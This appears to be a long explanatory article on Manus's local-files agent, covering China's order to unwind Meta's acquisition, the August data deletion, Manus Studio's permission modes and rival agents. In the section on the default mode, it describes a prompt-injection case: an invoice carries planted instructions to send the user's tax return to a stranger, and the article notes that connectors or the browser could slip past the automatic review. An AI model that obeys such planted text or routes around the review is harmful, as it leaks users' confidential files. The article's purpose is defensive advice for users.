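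Anthropic also advises Claude Cowork users to extend internet access only to sites they trust. The accountant could take a similar precaution by disconnecting Gmail. The agent doesn't need email to rename files, and without it a hijacked agent has one less way to send those files out.

Backups are the best protection against an honest mistake, because they work even if the user, the agent and the reviewer all miss it. Manus recommends copying the folder, or saving a version in Git, before the agent edits or renames many files. The copy should be somewhere the agent can't change it. A synchronised folder isn't enough, since it may copy deletions too. If the accountant has the agent work on a copy of the invoice folder, any invoices the script overwrites are still in the original.

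## China's order to undo Meta's purchase, January to September 2026

Meta announced its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025 without disclosing the price. The Wall Street Journal put it at more than $2 billion, according to Fortune's *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025), and Axios estimated about $2.5 billion. Meta planned to keep selling Manus as a separate service and to use its agent in Meta's products, including the Meta AI assistant. Xiao Hong, the chief executive of Manus, said the sale wouldn't change "how Manus works or how decisions are made".

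Manus's early backers included the Chinese investors Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG. A Meta spokesperson said the deal would leave "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI" and that Manus would stop operating in China. Meta was probably trying to reassure Washington, since the US Treasury had already reviewed Benchmark's investment in Manus. In Beijing, the promise meant that an American company would take complete control of a product that Chinese engineers had started.

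Meta's purchase of Manus was already complete when China ordered the companies to reverse it, though most headlines say that China "blocked" the deal. Manus gives 29 December as the date Meta acquired it, and Meta later paid the earlier investors and moved Manus employees into its Singapore offices. The separation therefore took months and eventually affected users' accounts.

### From the January inquiry to the April order

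On 8 January 2026 China's Commerce Ministry announced that it would work with other departments to assess the purchase under rules on export controls, technology transfers, outbound investment, cross-border data and cross-border mergers. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, stresses that the ministry was listing questions and never announced a finding on any of them.

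Manus released My Computer on 16 March, 67 days into the review. The announcement page had a banner reading "Manus is now part of Meta". Users who gave the agent access to a folder that spring were giving it to a company that might soon change owners.

Ten days later the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave the country for the time being. Subscription Insider's *Manus Service Change Brings Refunds, Data Deletion and Outage* (2026) identifies the two as co-founders. According to Chambers, the newspaper described the advice as guidance, not a formal exit ban, though some accounts call it a travel ban. The difference may have mattered little to the executives, since ignoring the advice would have been a considerable risk. On 2 April the Commerce Ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

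An office of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, issued the one-sentence order on 27 April. In the English version in Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the office prohibits foreign investment in "the Manus acquisition project" and orders the parties to revoke the deal. The statement didn't name Meta, as OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) points out, and it gave no reasons. Asked about the order the next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said only that the government makes such decisions in accordance with the law.

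Meta responded that the purchase had complied with the law and that the company expected "an appropriate resolution". By then My Computer had been available for six weeks.

### Why China claimed authority over a Singapore company

The commission's office acted under foreign investment rules that took effect in January 2021. These rules allow it to review a purchase in a sensitive sector if the foreign buyer gains control. The sectors include "key technologies" and important internet products, and *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026), by the law firm Withers, places Manus in both. If the office finds a threat to national security, it can prohibit the investment or, if the investment has already happened, make the parties dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation. Withers describes the Manus order as the first time China had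 publicly blocked a purchase under these rules.

But the rules apply to investment in China, and Meta had bought a company in Singapore. Since the order doesn't explain how the rules could apply, Chambers reconstructs the likely reasoning:

1. Manus began in China. Engineers at a company called Beijing Butterfly Effect, established in April 2022, developed the early version, and Xiao still owned 28% of that company in early 2025.
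2. The order refers to the Manus "project", not to shares in a Singapore company. The office may therefore have treated the Beijing company, the Singapore company, the staff and the technology as parts of one continuing business.
3. China's foreign investment law covers investments made "directly or indirectly". By buying the Singapore company, Meta could have been investing indirectly in whatever part of the project was still Chinese.
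4. The purchase gave Meta control of the project, which made it subject to review.

The third step is the weakest. Manus had shut down its China team by July 2025, so there wasn't much left in China for Meta to invest in. Some operations apparently remained there, because Meta promised to wind them down. Chambers concedes that the order doesn't identify the legal link between the project's Chinese origins and the sale in Singapore.

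Withers lists three further grounds that commentators have suggested, one of which is that Manus's technology was subject to export controls. China restricts the export of technology for personalised recommendations, and Withers thinks Manus's reasoning engine probably fell into that category. That seems doubtful, because Manus's agent carries out tasks and depends heavily on other companies' models. Chambers examines a different entry on China's list of restricted technologies, which covers AI interaction technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. It concludes that public evidence can't show whether Manus was covered.

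Another suggested ground for the order is that Manus had trained its system on the personal data of people in China. The agent was never on sale there, so the company can't have collected much of that data through it, but could have had some from other sources.

The last ground, that nobody asked for a review before the sale, is much stronger. The rules require buyers to apply in advance but set no specific penalty for failing to do so. The worst the office can do is order the parties to undo the deal. According to Withers, most foreign investors and their advisers had therefore seen little benefit in applying. If Meta had applied, the office would have had 15 business days to decide whether it wanted a review. A general review would then have taken 30 business days, or an in-depth one 60, which the office could extend. Meta may have sincerely believed that a purchase in Singapore didn't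 require an application. Still, a delay of a few months would have harmed Meta less than losing the company.

### Arguments for and against the order

Supporters of the order can point to the case of TikTok, in which the United States ordered ByteDance, a Chinese company, to give up a business that, like Meta, it had finished buying long before. In 2017 a ByteDance subsidiary bought Musical.ly, an American video app that became part of TikTok. The American committee that screens foreign investment later reviewed the purchase, and in August 2020 the US government ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business.

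The American case had a clearer basis, though. Musical.ly had a business, users and data in the United States, and TikTok went on operating there. The US government also had to defend its later law against TikTok in court, and the Supreme Court upheld it in a published opinion in January 2025. Meta and Manus couldn't challenge China's order in court, because Chinese law doesn't allow appeals against these security decisions.

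Chambers argues that the lack of an appeal is less harsh than it looks. Chinese law lets companies consult the office, answer questions and change a deal before a decision, so the order probably followed a failed attempt to reach agreement. That may be right, but it isn't clear from the order whether these talks took place.

Governments other than China's also intervene in foreign deals. In 2001 the European Commission prohibited a merger between General Electric and Honeywell, both American companies. It had authority because each had more than €250 million in annual sales in Europe. But Manus had no sales in China, so China could not have used the same test.

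Chambers also argues that China faces an economic risk. Startups can use its engineers, data and cheap electricity to build a product, then move abroad and sell to a large American company. If enough of them do, China loses its most promising AI companies just as they become valuable, and the buyers may be removing future competitors. The order serves as a warning to other founders not to do what Manus did.

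Founders might respond by leaving China sooner or by starting their companies abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Acquisition of AI Firm Manus* (2026) predicted that the decision would have a chilling effect on China's AI sector. The order does not indicate how long a company must have been gone, or how few ties it must have left, before it stops counting as Chinese for this purpose. Even Chambers, which is broadly sympathetic to the decision, acknowledges that the boundary is blurred.

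China's claim to some authority over Manus is plausible because the product came from there. The government has never explained why it considers the sale a threat to national security, so that claim is impossible to assess. Withers notes reports that Beijing has since moved to require government approval before ByteDance, Moonshot AI and other major Chinese technology companies accept American money.

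### Separation from Meta

At the start of June, Meta barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus for internal projects. News Times' *Meta starts unwinding Manus deal by splitting operations, data*, which reprints a Bloomberg article, quotes an internal memo that described Meta as "sunsetting" Manus, meaning that Meta was moving its own work off the service. Manus stayed open to customers and kept adding features, and users could still connect it to Instagram and Meta's Ads Manager.

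Meta had shared tools and data with Manus and had begun using the agent's technology in products including Instagram, according to eWeek's *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart* (2026). Shares can be transferred back fairly easily, but it is much harder to confirm that every copy of the shared data has been deleted, and the engineers will still know what they learned from each other.

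Manus's founders also needed money to buy the company back. Stan reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026) that they were exploring ways to raise about $1 billion, at most half of what Meta had paid. The former investors were an obvious source for the rest, since they had just received Meta's money. In July, Reuters reported that Tencent was in talks to become the largest shareholder. Caixin later reported that former investors had bought Manus back for $2 billion.

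On 11 August Manus told users that it would soon be independent again and would have to delete some of their data. In *A Note to Our Users* (2026), Manus said the deletion was part of the separation from Meta and was necessary "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific jurisdictions", and denied that there had been a security breach. It didn't name the jurisdictions, explain the requirements or say how many users were affected.

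Manus deleted data created under Meta's ownership but let users save a copy and upload it again two days later. A rule against keeping the data at all probably wouldn't have allowed this. The rule may instead have required users to transfer the data themselves from the Meta-owned company to the independent one. This is a guess, and it doesn't explain why only some regions were affected.

Manus says it stores user data in the United States and Singapore and will continue to do so. Which governments claim authority over the company also matters to people with confidential files. China's order concerned ownership, not user data, but it showed that the Chinese government considers Manus subject to its authority despite the company's move to Singapore.

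### What Manus deleted

The deletion applied to accounts in the affected regions. According to Manus' *Service Change Overview*, how much was deleted depended mainly on the account's age. If someone had opened an account before 29 December 2025 and hadn't changed its email address or other user information since, Manus kept the account but deleted every task created or updated from that date on, including tasks begun earlier. Manus completely deleted newer accounts and those whose user information had changed.

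People who joined Manus because of My Computer had newer accounts, so those in affected regions lost everything unless they had made backups. They needed a small account backup to prove who they were and a larger one containing their tasks. Manus automatically emailed the account backup to anyone who had forgotten it, but users had to save the task backup themselves.

Affected users had until 7:59 a.m. Singapore time on 23 August, which was the evening of 22 August in New York. *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the deadline as 24 August, which was too late. Affected users then couldn't use Manus until 8 a.m. on 25 August. Customer support also closed for those two days, even for people whose accounts weren't affected.

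Manus cancelled affected subscriptions that had started after Meta's purchase, refunded part of the price and gave those customers free access until the deletion began. Those who returned could get 90% off their first month if they claimed the offer by late November. Customers with older subscriptions kept them and received a month's worth of extra credits.

Manus was ending Facebook logins, so users who had signed up only through Facebook had to add another way to log in before they could make a backup. According to Meta's *Manage your Manus AI connection in Accounts Center*, signing up through Facebook had also shared information from a user's Meta accounts with Manus.

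### What happened to My Computer tasks and local files

Manus released My Computer 11 weeks after Meta's purchase and 160 days before the deletion, so every task users had run with it was recent enough to be deleted if their account was affected.

The backup instructions in Manus's *Service Change Overview* don't mention My Computer or files on users' computers. According to the instructions, the task backup contains tasks, generated files such as websites and slides, and configuration data. Manus's list of what it might delete is similar but also includes accounts, subscription records and permissions for connectors.

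Local files were almost certainly unaffected. The files My Computer works on stay on the user's disk, and nothing on the list suggests that Manus would delete them there. The list does include "all Manus-generated artifacts", which could worry a user whose agent had saved a report to a local folder, but Manus's examples are items it keeps in the cloud. Manus did not explicitly confirm that local files were exempt.

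For an affected user, the parts of a My Computer task fared differently:

| Part of the task | Where it was | What happened in August | How the user could get it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in the chosen folder | The user's computer | Almost certainly nothing | No need |
| The record of requests, commands and results | Manus's cloud | Manus deleted it | From the task backup |
| Websites, slides and other work stored online | Manus's cloud | Manus deleted it | From the task backup |
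| Permission to use Gmail or another connector | Manus's cloud | Manus deleted it | From the task backup, then by switching the connector on again |

If the accountant from the earlier example had an affected account, the 300 invoices would have kept their new names and the script would have stayed in the folder. Manus would have deleted the text of the sample invoice and the nine pictures that the agent had sent to the cloud, which some accountants might have welcomed.

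But the record was also the best evidence of what the agent had done. If the script had overwritten three invoices and the accountant had noticed only in September, the first and last file lists in the task record would have shown the loss, and the first would have given the original names. Without a task backup, both lists would have been gone.

Manus recommended saving backups to Google Drive or OneDrive. An accountant who did so would have stored the invoice data, in encrypted form, on another company's servers. Manus also warned users not to rename or move the backup files, because that could make them unusable. Anyone who had scheduled the agent to tidy the Downloads folder every morning would have been wise to pause that task before downloading a backup there.

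My Computer also stopped working for affected users during the two-day closure, because the agent plans in the cloud. A person running OpenClaw with a local model would not have had this problem.

According to Manus, users could restore their tasks only once, but could combine several backups when they did. The guide doesn't explain whether a restored task would still be linked to its local folder, or whether "configuration data" included scheduled jobs. On 1 September, when Manus announced that it was independent again, it told users with an unused backup that there was no deadline for restoring it.

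### The October 2026 funding

Investors quickly put more money into the independent company. On 17 September, Bloomberg reported that Manus was close to raising $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, according to 凤凰网's *消息称Manus即将完成5亿美元融资，估值40亿美元* (2026). That would make it China's most valuable AI agent startup. On 8 October, Butterfly Effect announced that it had completed the round, raising more than $500 million.

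AsiaOne reported that Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round and that Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also invested. Nine months after Meta promised to end Chinese ownership of the company, Chinese investors were again among its main owners.

Unnamed people gave Bloomberg the $4 billion valuation three weeks before the announcement, when the terms could still change. If it is right and includes the new money, the company was worth about $3.5 billion before the round, a paper gain of 75% on the $2 billion that investors had paid to buy it back. Benchmark did not share in that gain because its former stake had gone to Tencent.

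## Manus Studio, the desktop agent since September 2026

Manus released version 2.0 on 28 September 2026, 27 days after it resumed independent operations. The desktop app became Manus Studio and gained the ability to operate apps on screen, a new harness, and new rules about what the agent may do without asking. The release was for users outside China. According to 智东西's *Manus 2.0突然发布！挑战Meta Muse* (2026), the company was still assembling a team to build a product for the Chinese market.

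My Computer is still the core of the app. According to the Manus manual, users start a local task by switching on "Work locally" in the chat box, choosing a folder as the workspace and checking the permission mode. If they don't choose a folder, Manus picks one, which it calls an Automatic workspace.

Studio also has editors for documents, websites, games and video, so users can correct the agent's work by hand. A Manus employee described using the video editor on 125 clips from a trip, almost two hours of footage on an external drive. The agent transcribed the clips, looked at sample frames from each and produced a cut of 12 minutes 48 seconds, then shortened it to 10 minutes 50 seconds. This job was more demanding than any of the March examples with local files, and nobody had to upload the footage by hand. The employee estimated that a first version is usually 80 to 90 percent finished,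 so an editor is useful for completing it.

### Cascade

Cascade, the new harness, starts each project with few tools and adds specialised ones, such as video tools, when needed. Manus reported that Cascade reduced token use by 23.2%, time by 28.2% and cost by 32% in one tested configuration. 张 describes these figures as internal test data in *Manus母公司蝴蝶效应完成逾5亿美元融资，腾讯、红杉中国跟投*. Manus also promised "better results" in the announcement, which Releasebot reprints, but gave no figure for quality.

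The cost fell by more than the harness alone seems to explain. If Manus paid only for tokens and machine time, at unchanged prices, its costs should have fallen by 23.2% to 28.2%, so something must also have become cheaper per unit. If tokens were the only cost, each one cost about 11% less than before. Cascade may reuse more cached text, or Manus may have moved some work to a cheaper model, which would have little to do with the harness.

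Cascade also seems to depart from the company's July 2025 advice, in which Ji Yichao recommended leaving every tool's description in place to keep the cached text at the start of the record unchanged. The two approaches may be compatible, since a harness can add new descriptions at the end without changing that text. Either way, users should benefit if Manus keeps its rates the same, because credits pay partly for tokens.

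### Computer Use

Many desktop programs have buttons and menus but no commands. In March the agent could have renamed the accountant's invoices, but it would have struggled to enter them in a bookkeeping program that had no commands. Computer Use lets it click and type in the program's window, roughly as a person would.

Manus asks the user for permission the first time a job requires the agent to use a particular app. Two of the answers, "Always allow" and "Never", apply to every agent on the computer until the user changes them in the settings. An accountant who chooses "Always allow" to get one batch of invoices entered therefore also lets agents use the bookkeeping program for later tasks. On a Mac, the user may also have to give Manus the Screen Recording permission.

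The agent works in a separate area on screen, so the user can carry on with something else. Manus also calls this area a workspace, but it is unrelated to the folder of that name.

Screen Recording is a broad permission, and the planning still happens in the cloud, so pictures of whatever window the agent is working in probably go there too, including any client balances it shows. Mistakes can also be harder to undo than they are with files, because restoring a copy of the invoice folder won't reverse a payment the agent entered in the wrong account.

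### Remote Control from a phone

Manus presented Remote Control as part of version 2.0, but an earlier form already existed. By June, the App Store release notes for the Manus phone app included "Control your PC directly from your phone". The September version runs on Computer Use, so the agent can operate apps on the remote computer as well as find files.

In Manus's example, someone in a taxi needs a slide deck from a computer at home. They ask the agent for the latest one in a particular folder, watch the desktop live on their phone while it searches, and can ask for a PDF instead. This is close to the contract example from March but adds the live view, which gives the user some chance of noticing that the agent has opened the wrong file.

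The "Keep this computer awake" setting works only while the home computer is plugged in. The first time a phone connects, the computer displays the phone's name and a verification code, and someone has to authorise the phone at the computer, so this step can't be done remotely.

An authorised phone can view the whole screen and control the computer, which is far more than a task involving one folder needs. Anyone who loses the phone should remove it from the list of authorised devices in Studio. Ending a session with Studio's shortcut also locks the computer, which is a sensible precaution when nobody is sitting at it.

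At the March launch, Manus did not make clear how users away from their computers would answer approval requests. With a live view and full control, they should be able to answer from their phones.

### The three permission modes

Version 2.0 introduced permission modes, which are the third set of approval rules since March:

- **March announcement:** the user approves every terminal command.
- **Help centre, spring 2026:** commands run automatically in an authorised folder, and Manus asks about "sensitive" ones.
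- **Manus Studio, default mode:** the agent works freely in the workspace, and an automatic review checks network access and changes elsewhere.

The new rules are much clearer than the second set, because "outside this folder" is easier to understand than "sensitive". Users choose one of three modes:

| Mode | Changes inside the workspace | Changes outside the workspace | Network access by commands | Reading other files |
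|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for approval | Unclear: the manual's main text and its FAQ differ | Need the user's approval | Needs the user's approval | Possible for any file the user's account can open |
| Approve for me (default) | Allowed | Need approval from the automatic review or the user | Needs approval from the automatic review or the user | Possible for any file the user's account can open |
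| Full access | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Possible for any file the user's account can open |

The last column is the most likely to surprise people, because the two approval modes limit changes but not reading. Even if the accountant chooses the invoice folder as the workspace, a command can open a tax return in another folder, and its text then becomes part of a task in Manus's cloud.

There may be a technical reason for this. Programs such as Python have to read files across the disk just to start, so a harness that blocked all reading outside the workspace would break many of the tools the agent needs. But Studio can read only what the user's account can open, so someone could run it from a second account on the same computer, one without access to their private documents. This is less convenient, but it restricts reading in a way the permission modes don't.

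#### Does Ask for approval cover everything?

Manus describes its strictest mode, Ask for approval, in two different ways. In the main text of the manual, four things need approval in both approval modes: network access, changes to files outside the workspace, a change of the task's working folder, and full access for a single command. By this description, the modes differ only in who approves. In the FAQ on the same page, Manus writes that Ask for approval "asks before every local action", and defines a local action as a command, a file change or another action on the computer.

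Under the FAQ's rule, the accountant would get an approval request for each of the seven commands in the invoice example, as Manus promised in March. Under the main text's rule, there might be none, since everything happens inside the workspace. The FAQ's rule would also give the user some control over what the agent reads, because a command that opens the tax return would need approval.

Manus warns that commands can read other files, then immediately recommends the "Ask for approval" mode for computers with sensitive data. This advice makes most sense if the FAQ is right, but it doesn't prove that it is. Users can check by selecting the mode and asking Manus to list the files in a harmless folder. If no approval request appears, the mode doesn't cover every action.

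#### What the default mode does

In "Approve for me", the automatic review approves actions it considers safe and blocks those it considers high-risk, such as sending private keys to the internet. Manus asks the user only when an action needs their decision. If the review can't finish, the action doesn't run. The manual doesn't give a miss rate for this reviewer, so outsiders can't compare it with Anthropic's.

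The review wouldn't have saved the accountant's overwritten invoices, because it checks only actions that need approval, and a script that renames files inside the workspace doesn't. In the invoice task, it might have checked just the download of the program that extracts text from PDFs, and the script would still have overwritten three invoices without anyone's approval. The mode protects the rest of the computer from the task, but a backup is the only protection for files in the workspace.

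Planted instructions are harder to guard against. An invoice might contain instructions to find the user's tax return and send it to a stranger. In the default mode, the agent can read the return. Sending it with a command requires network access, so the review has a chance to block it. But the agent might instead use the Gmail connector, which runs in the cloud and isn't obviously a "local action", or a browser that the user has allowed under Computer Use. Manus may well check these routes separately, but the permission modes, as the manual describes them, cover actions on the computer, and much of the risk lies in the accounts connected to it.

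Full access removes the limits on changes and network use. The manual is slightly contradictory here too. It says this mode "never asks", but also that Manus asks before requesting administrator rights. The second rule presumably applies in every mode.

The mode chosen at the start of a task becomes the default for new tasks, so a user who picks Full access for one task will start the next in Full access too unless they remember to change it back. A change made during a task applies only to that task, so switching to Full access partway through is safer than starting with it. In a Project (a group of related tasks with shared instructions), the default applies only within that Project.

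Windows users must take the extra step of clicking "Enable safe modes" and giving Windows permission to make the change before they can use either approval mode. This suggests that the operating system helps enforce the limits, which would make them harder for a confused or hijacked agent to bypass than an instruction to the model.

### Why Manus also rents out computers

On 30 April 2026, just over six weeks after releasing My Computer, Manus introduced its rented Cloud Computer. Manus said it was needed because "laptops sleep, disconnect, and shut down."

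My Computer has this weakness. In March Manus suggested scheduling local jobs and turning a rarely used Mac mini into a permanent assistant. In April its guide to the three places where the agent can work recommended the Cloud Computer for scheduled reports, databases and bots that answer messages day and night, and the desktop app for jobs that involve local files and apps. Manus had a commercial reason to steer people towards a rented machine, but its point about laptops is correct.

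Manus' *Understanding Cloud Computer Plans and Billing* lists plans at $10, $30 and $50 a month, with 1, 4 and 8 gigabytes of memory respectively. All three have two virtual processors. Many ordinary laptops have more memory than the most expensive plan, so customers are paying for a machine that stays on rather than for computing power, though moving to a larger plan restarts it.

The Cloud Computer can't access the user's own files, which is safer but inconvenient for many jobs. It also has no graphical desktop, according to Manus' *What is the Cloud Computer?*, so the agent can't use it to run the accountant's bookkeeping program. A weekly report based on files on a laptop still needs the laptop to be awake, unless someone copies them to the Cloud Computer first.

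If a customer stops paying, Manus shuts down the machine and deletes its files, tools and databases, but work the agent has already delivered stays in the chat history. Manus advises customers to save important files before they cancel, and suggests their own computer, through the desktop app, as one place to keep them. A personal computer is unreliable for work that must run all night, but files saved there remain after the subscription ends.

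Manus now sells Studio and Cloud Computer together. For example, a user can build a multiplayer game in Studio on their own computer, but the game needs a server that players can reach at any hour, so the set-up screen includes a step for buying a Cloud Computer.

The same release added Automations, which can start a task when an email, a Slack message or a calendar event arrives. The earlier scheduled tasks could start only at a set time. An email automation saves the accountant from checking for new invoices, but it also lets a stranger's message start the agent while nobody is watching. Choosing "Ask for approval" would be more cautious for any such job that touches local files, although the job would then have to wait for the user.

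### Flex and Cue

To connect an outside model through Manus Flex, users enter an API key, which identifies their account with the model's provider. They then choose a main model and its level of reasoning effort. The first partners, OpenRouter, Fireworks and Modal, together offer a wide range of models. Services other than the model still use Manus credits.

With Flex, people with confidential files know which company's model processes them, but the text still passes through Manus's cloud. The choice of model also affects security, because some models are much easier to hijack with prompt injection than others, and the cheapest may not be one of the resistant ones.

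Manus forbids model providers to train on the data of business customers who let it choose the model under its Team plan, introduced on 13 October at $20 a month per paid seat. With Flex, the provider's own terms presumably matter more, because the customer has a direct contract with the provider.

Cue, the separate app for personal agents, is built on the same infrastructure as Manus. Each agent has its own email address, phone number, wallet and computer. It can take a call and leave a summary, or pay for something within a budget the user has set. Users can put several agents in a group chat with a common goal. In Manus's example, one agent looks for venues for a launch event in New York, another makes a shortlist and a third prepares the slides. At launch, Cue was free but required an invitation code.

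*Manus这次，直接冲着“人”去了* (字母榜, 2026) summarised a post in which Xiao Hong, the chief executive, explained the idea. He suggested that something intelligent enough, with its own phone number, email, means of payment and computer, could perhaps be treated as a person. The article raised the practical objection that users who only want a job done may not enjoy managing a team.

Giving an agent its own accounts has a safety benefit, because an agent that writes from its own email address doesn't need access to the user's inbox. My Computer takes the opposite approach, since its purpose is to work with what the user already has.

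### Muse, Dots and the other rivals

Meta launched its own personal agent, Muse, on 8 September, a week after Manus became independent. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Muse is for adults and was at first available only in the United States. People message it in its own app or in WhatsApp. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent works across a person's everyday apps from a dedicated virtual machine with its own browser. The machine also holds the user's data.

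字母榜 put Muse at about 2.8 million downloads within its first weeks, when it led the free app charts in the United States and Canada. Bloomberg also reported its quick rise to the top of the app store charts, according to Constantin.

字母榜 also argued that Meta had learned from Manus, because Muse follows the central idea of the 2025 Manus agent, which was to give the agent its own computer to act on. Meta had the opportunity to learn this, having owned Manus for eight months. But by September 2026 several other companies had built agents in the same way, so the resemblance alone is weak evidence.

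OpenAI introduced its Dots agents on 29 September, the day after Manus 2.0. Each has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). Dots look for ways to help before the user asks. For example, a Dot might notice that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, check the shop's policy and, once the user approves, start a refund request.

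On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its $20-a-month plan. Individual customers had previously needed the $100 plan. What a Dot can do depends on the accounts and services the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). The release also brought Dots to the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

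The cheapest paid Manus plan costs the same, and the free plan lets people try My Computer on a small folder. Dots come with a ChatGPT subscription, which many people already have.

Muse and Dots compete more directly with Cue than with My Computer, because they get a person's information mainly through online accounts. My Computer's closer rivals for working with local files are Claude Cowork and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for longer office tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* reported that ChatGPT Work can use local files and apps directly in the ChatGPT desktop app.

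| Product | Where it acts | How it reaches the user's files |
|---|---|---|
| My Computer in Manus Studio | The user's Mac or PC | Directly, through commands and apps |
| ChatGPT Work, local mode | The user's computer | Directly, through files and apps |
| Claude Cowork, individual plans | Anthropic's servers, for new tasks since October | The desktop app fetches them as needed |
| Muse | Its own virtual machine | Through connected apps and what the user sends |
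| Dots | A cloud computer for each one | Through connected accounts and services |

Manus has one clear advantage over the version of ChatGPT Work described in Latent Space's *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*. Tasks in ChatGPT Work's local mode didn't appear on the web or a phone, and users couldn't move them to the cloud. Manus lets people direct a local task from a phone, and can temporarily move a task to the cloud when a feature doesn't work locally. OpenAI may have added similar features since, which would not be difficult.

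Manus's dependence on other companies' models is a bigger problem. 张 reports that some observers see less and less room for independent agent companies, as OpenAI and Anthropic build agents into their main products and open-source agents keep improving. OpenAI can also cut its costs in ways that Manus can't. In November it began sending Dots' simpler tasks to its own cheaper models, and it says its newer GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks. Manus can switch to a cheaper model too, but it has to pay the supplier's price, and the supplier may be selling a rival agent for the same $20.

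The accountant might reasonably use more than one of these products. A Dot with access to email could watch for late invoices and write to the suppliers, but it couldn't rename the 300 PDFs on the laptop unless the accountant first put them in an account it could reach.
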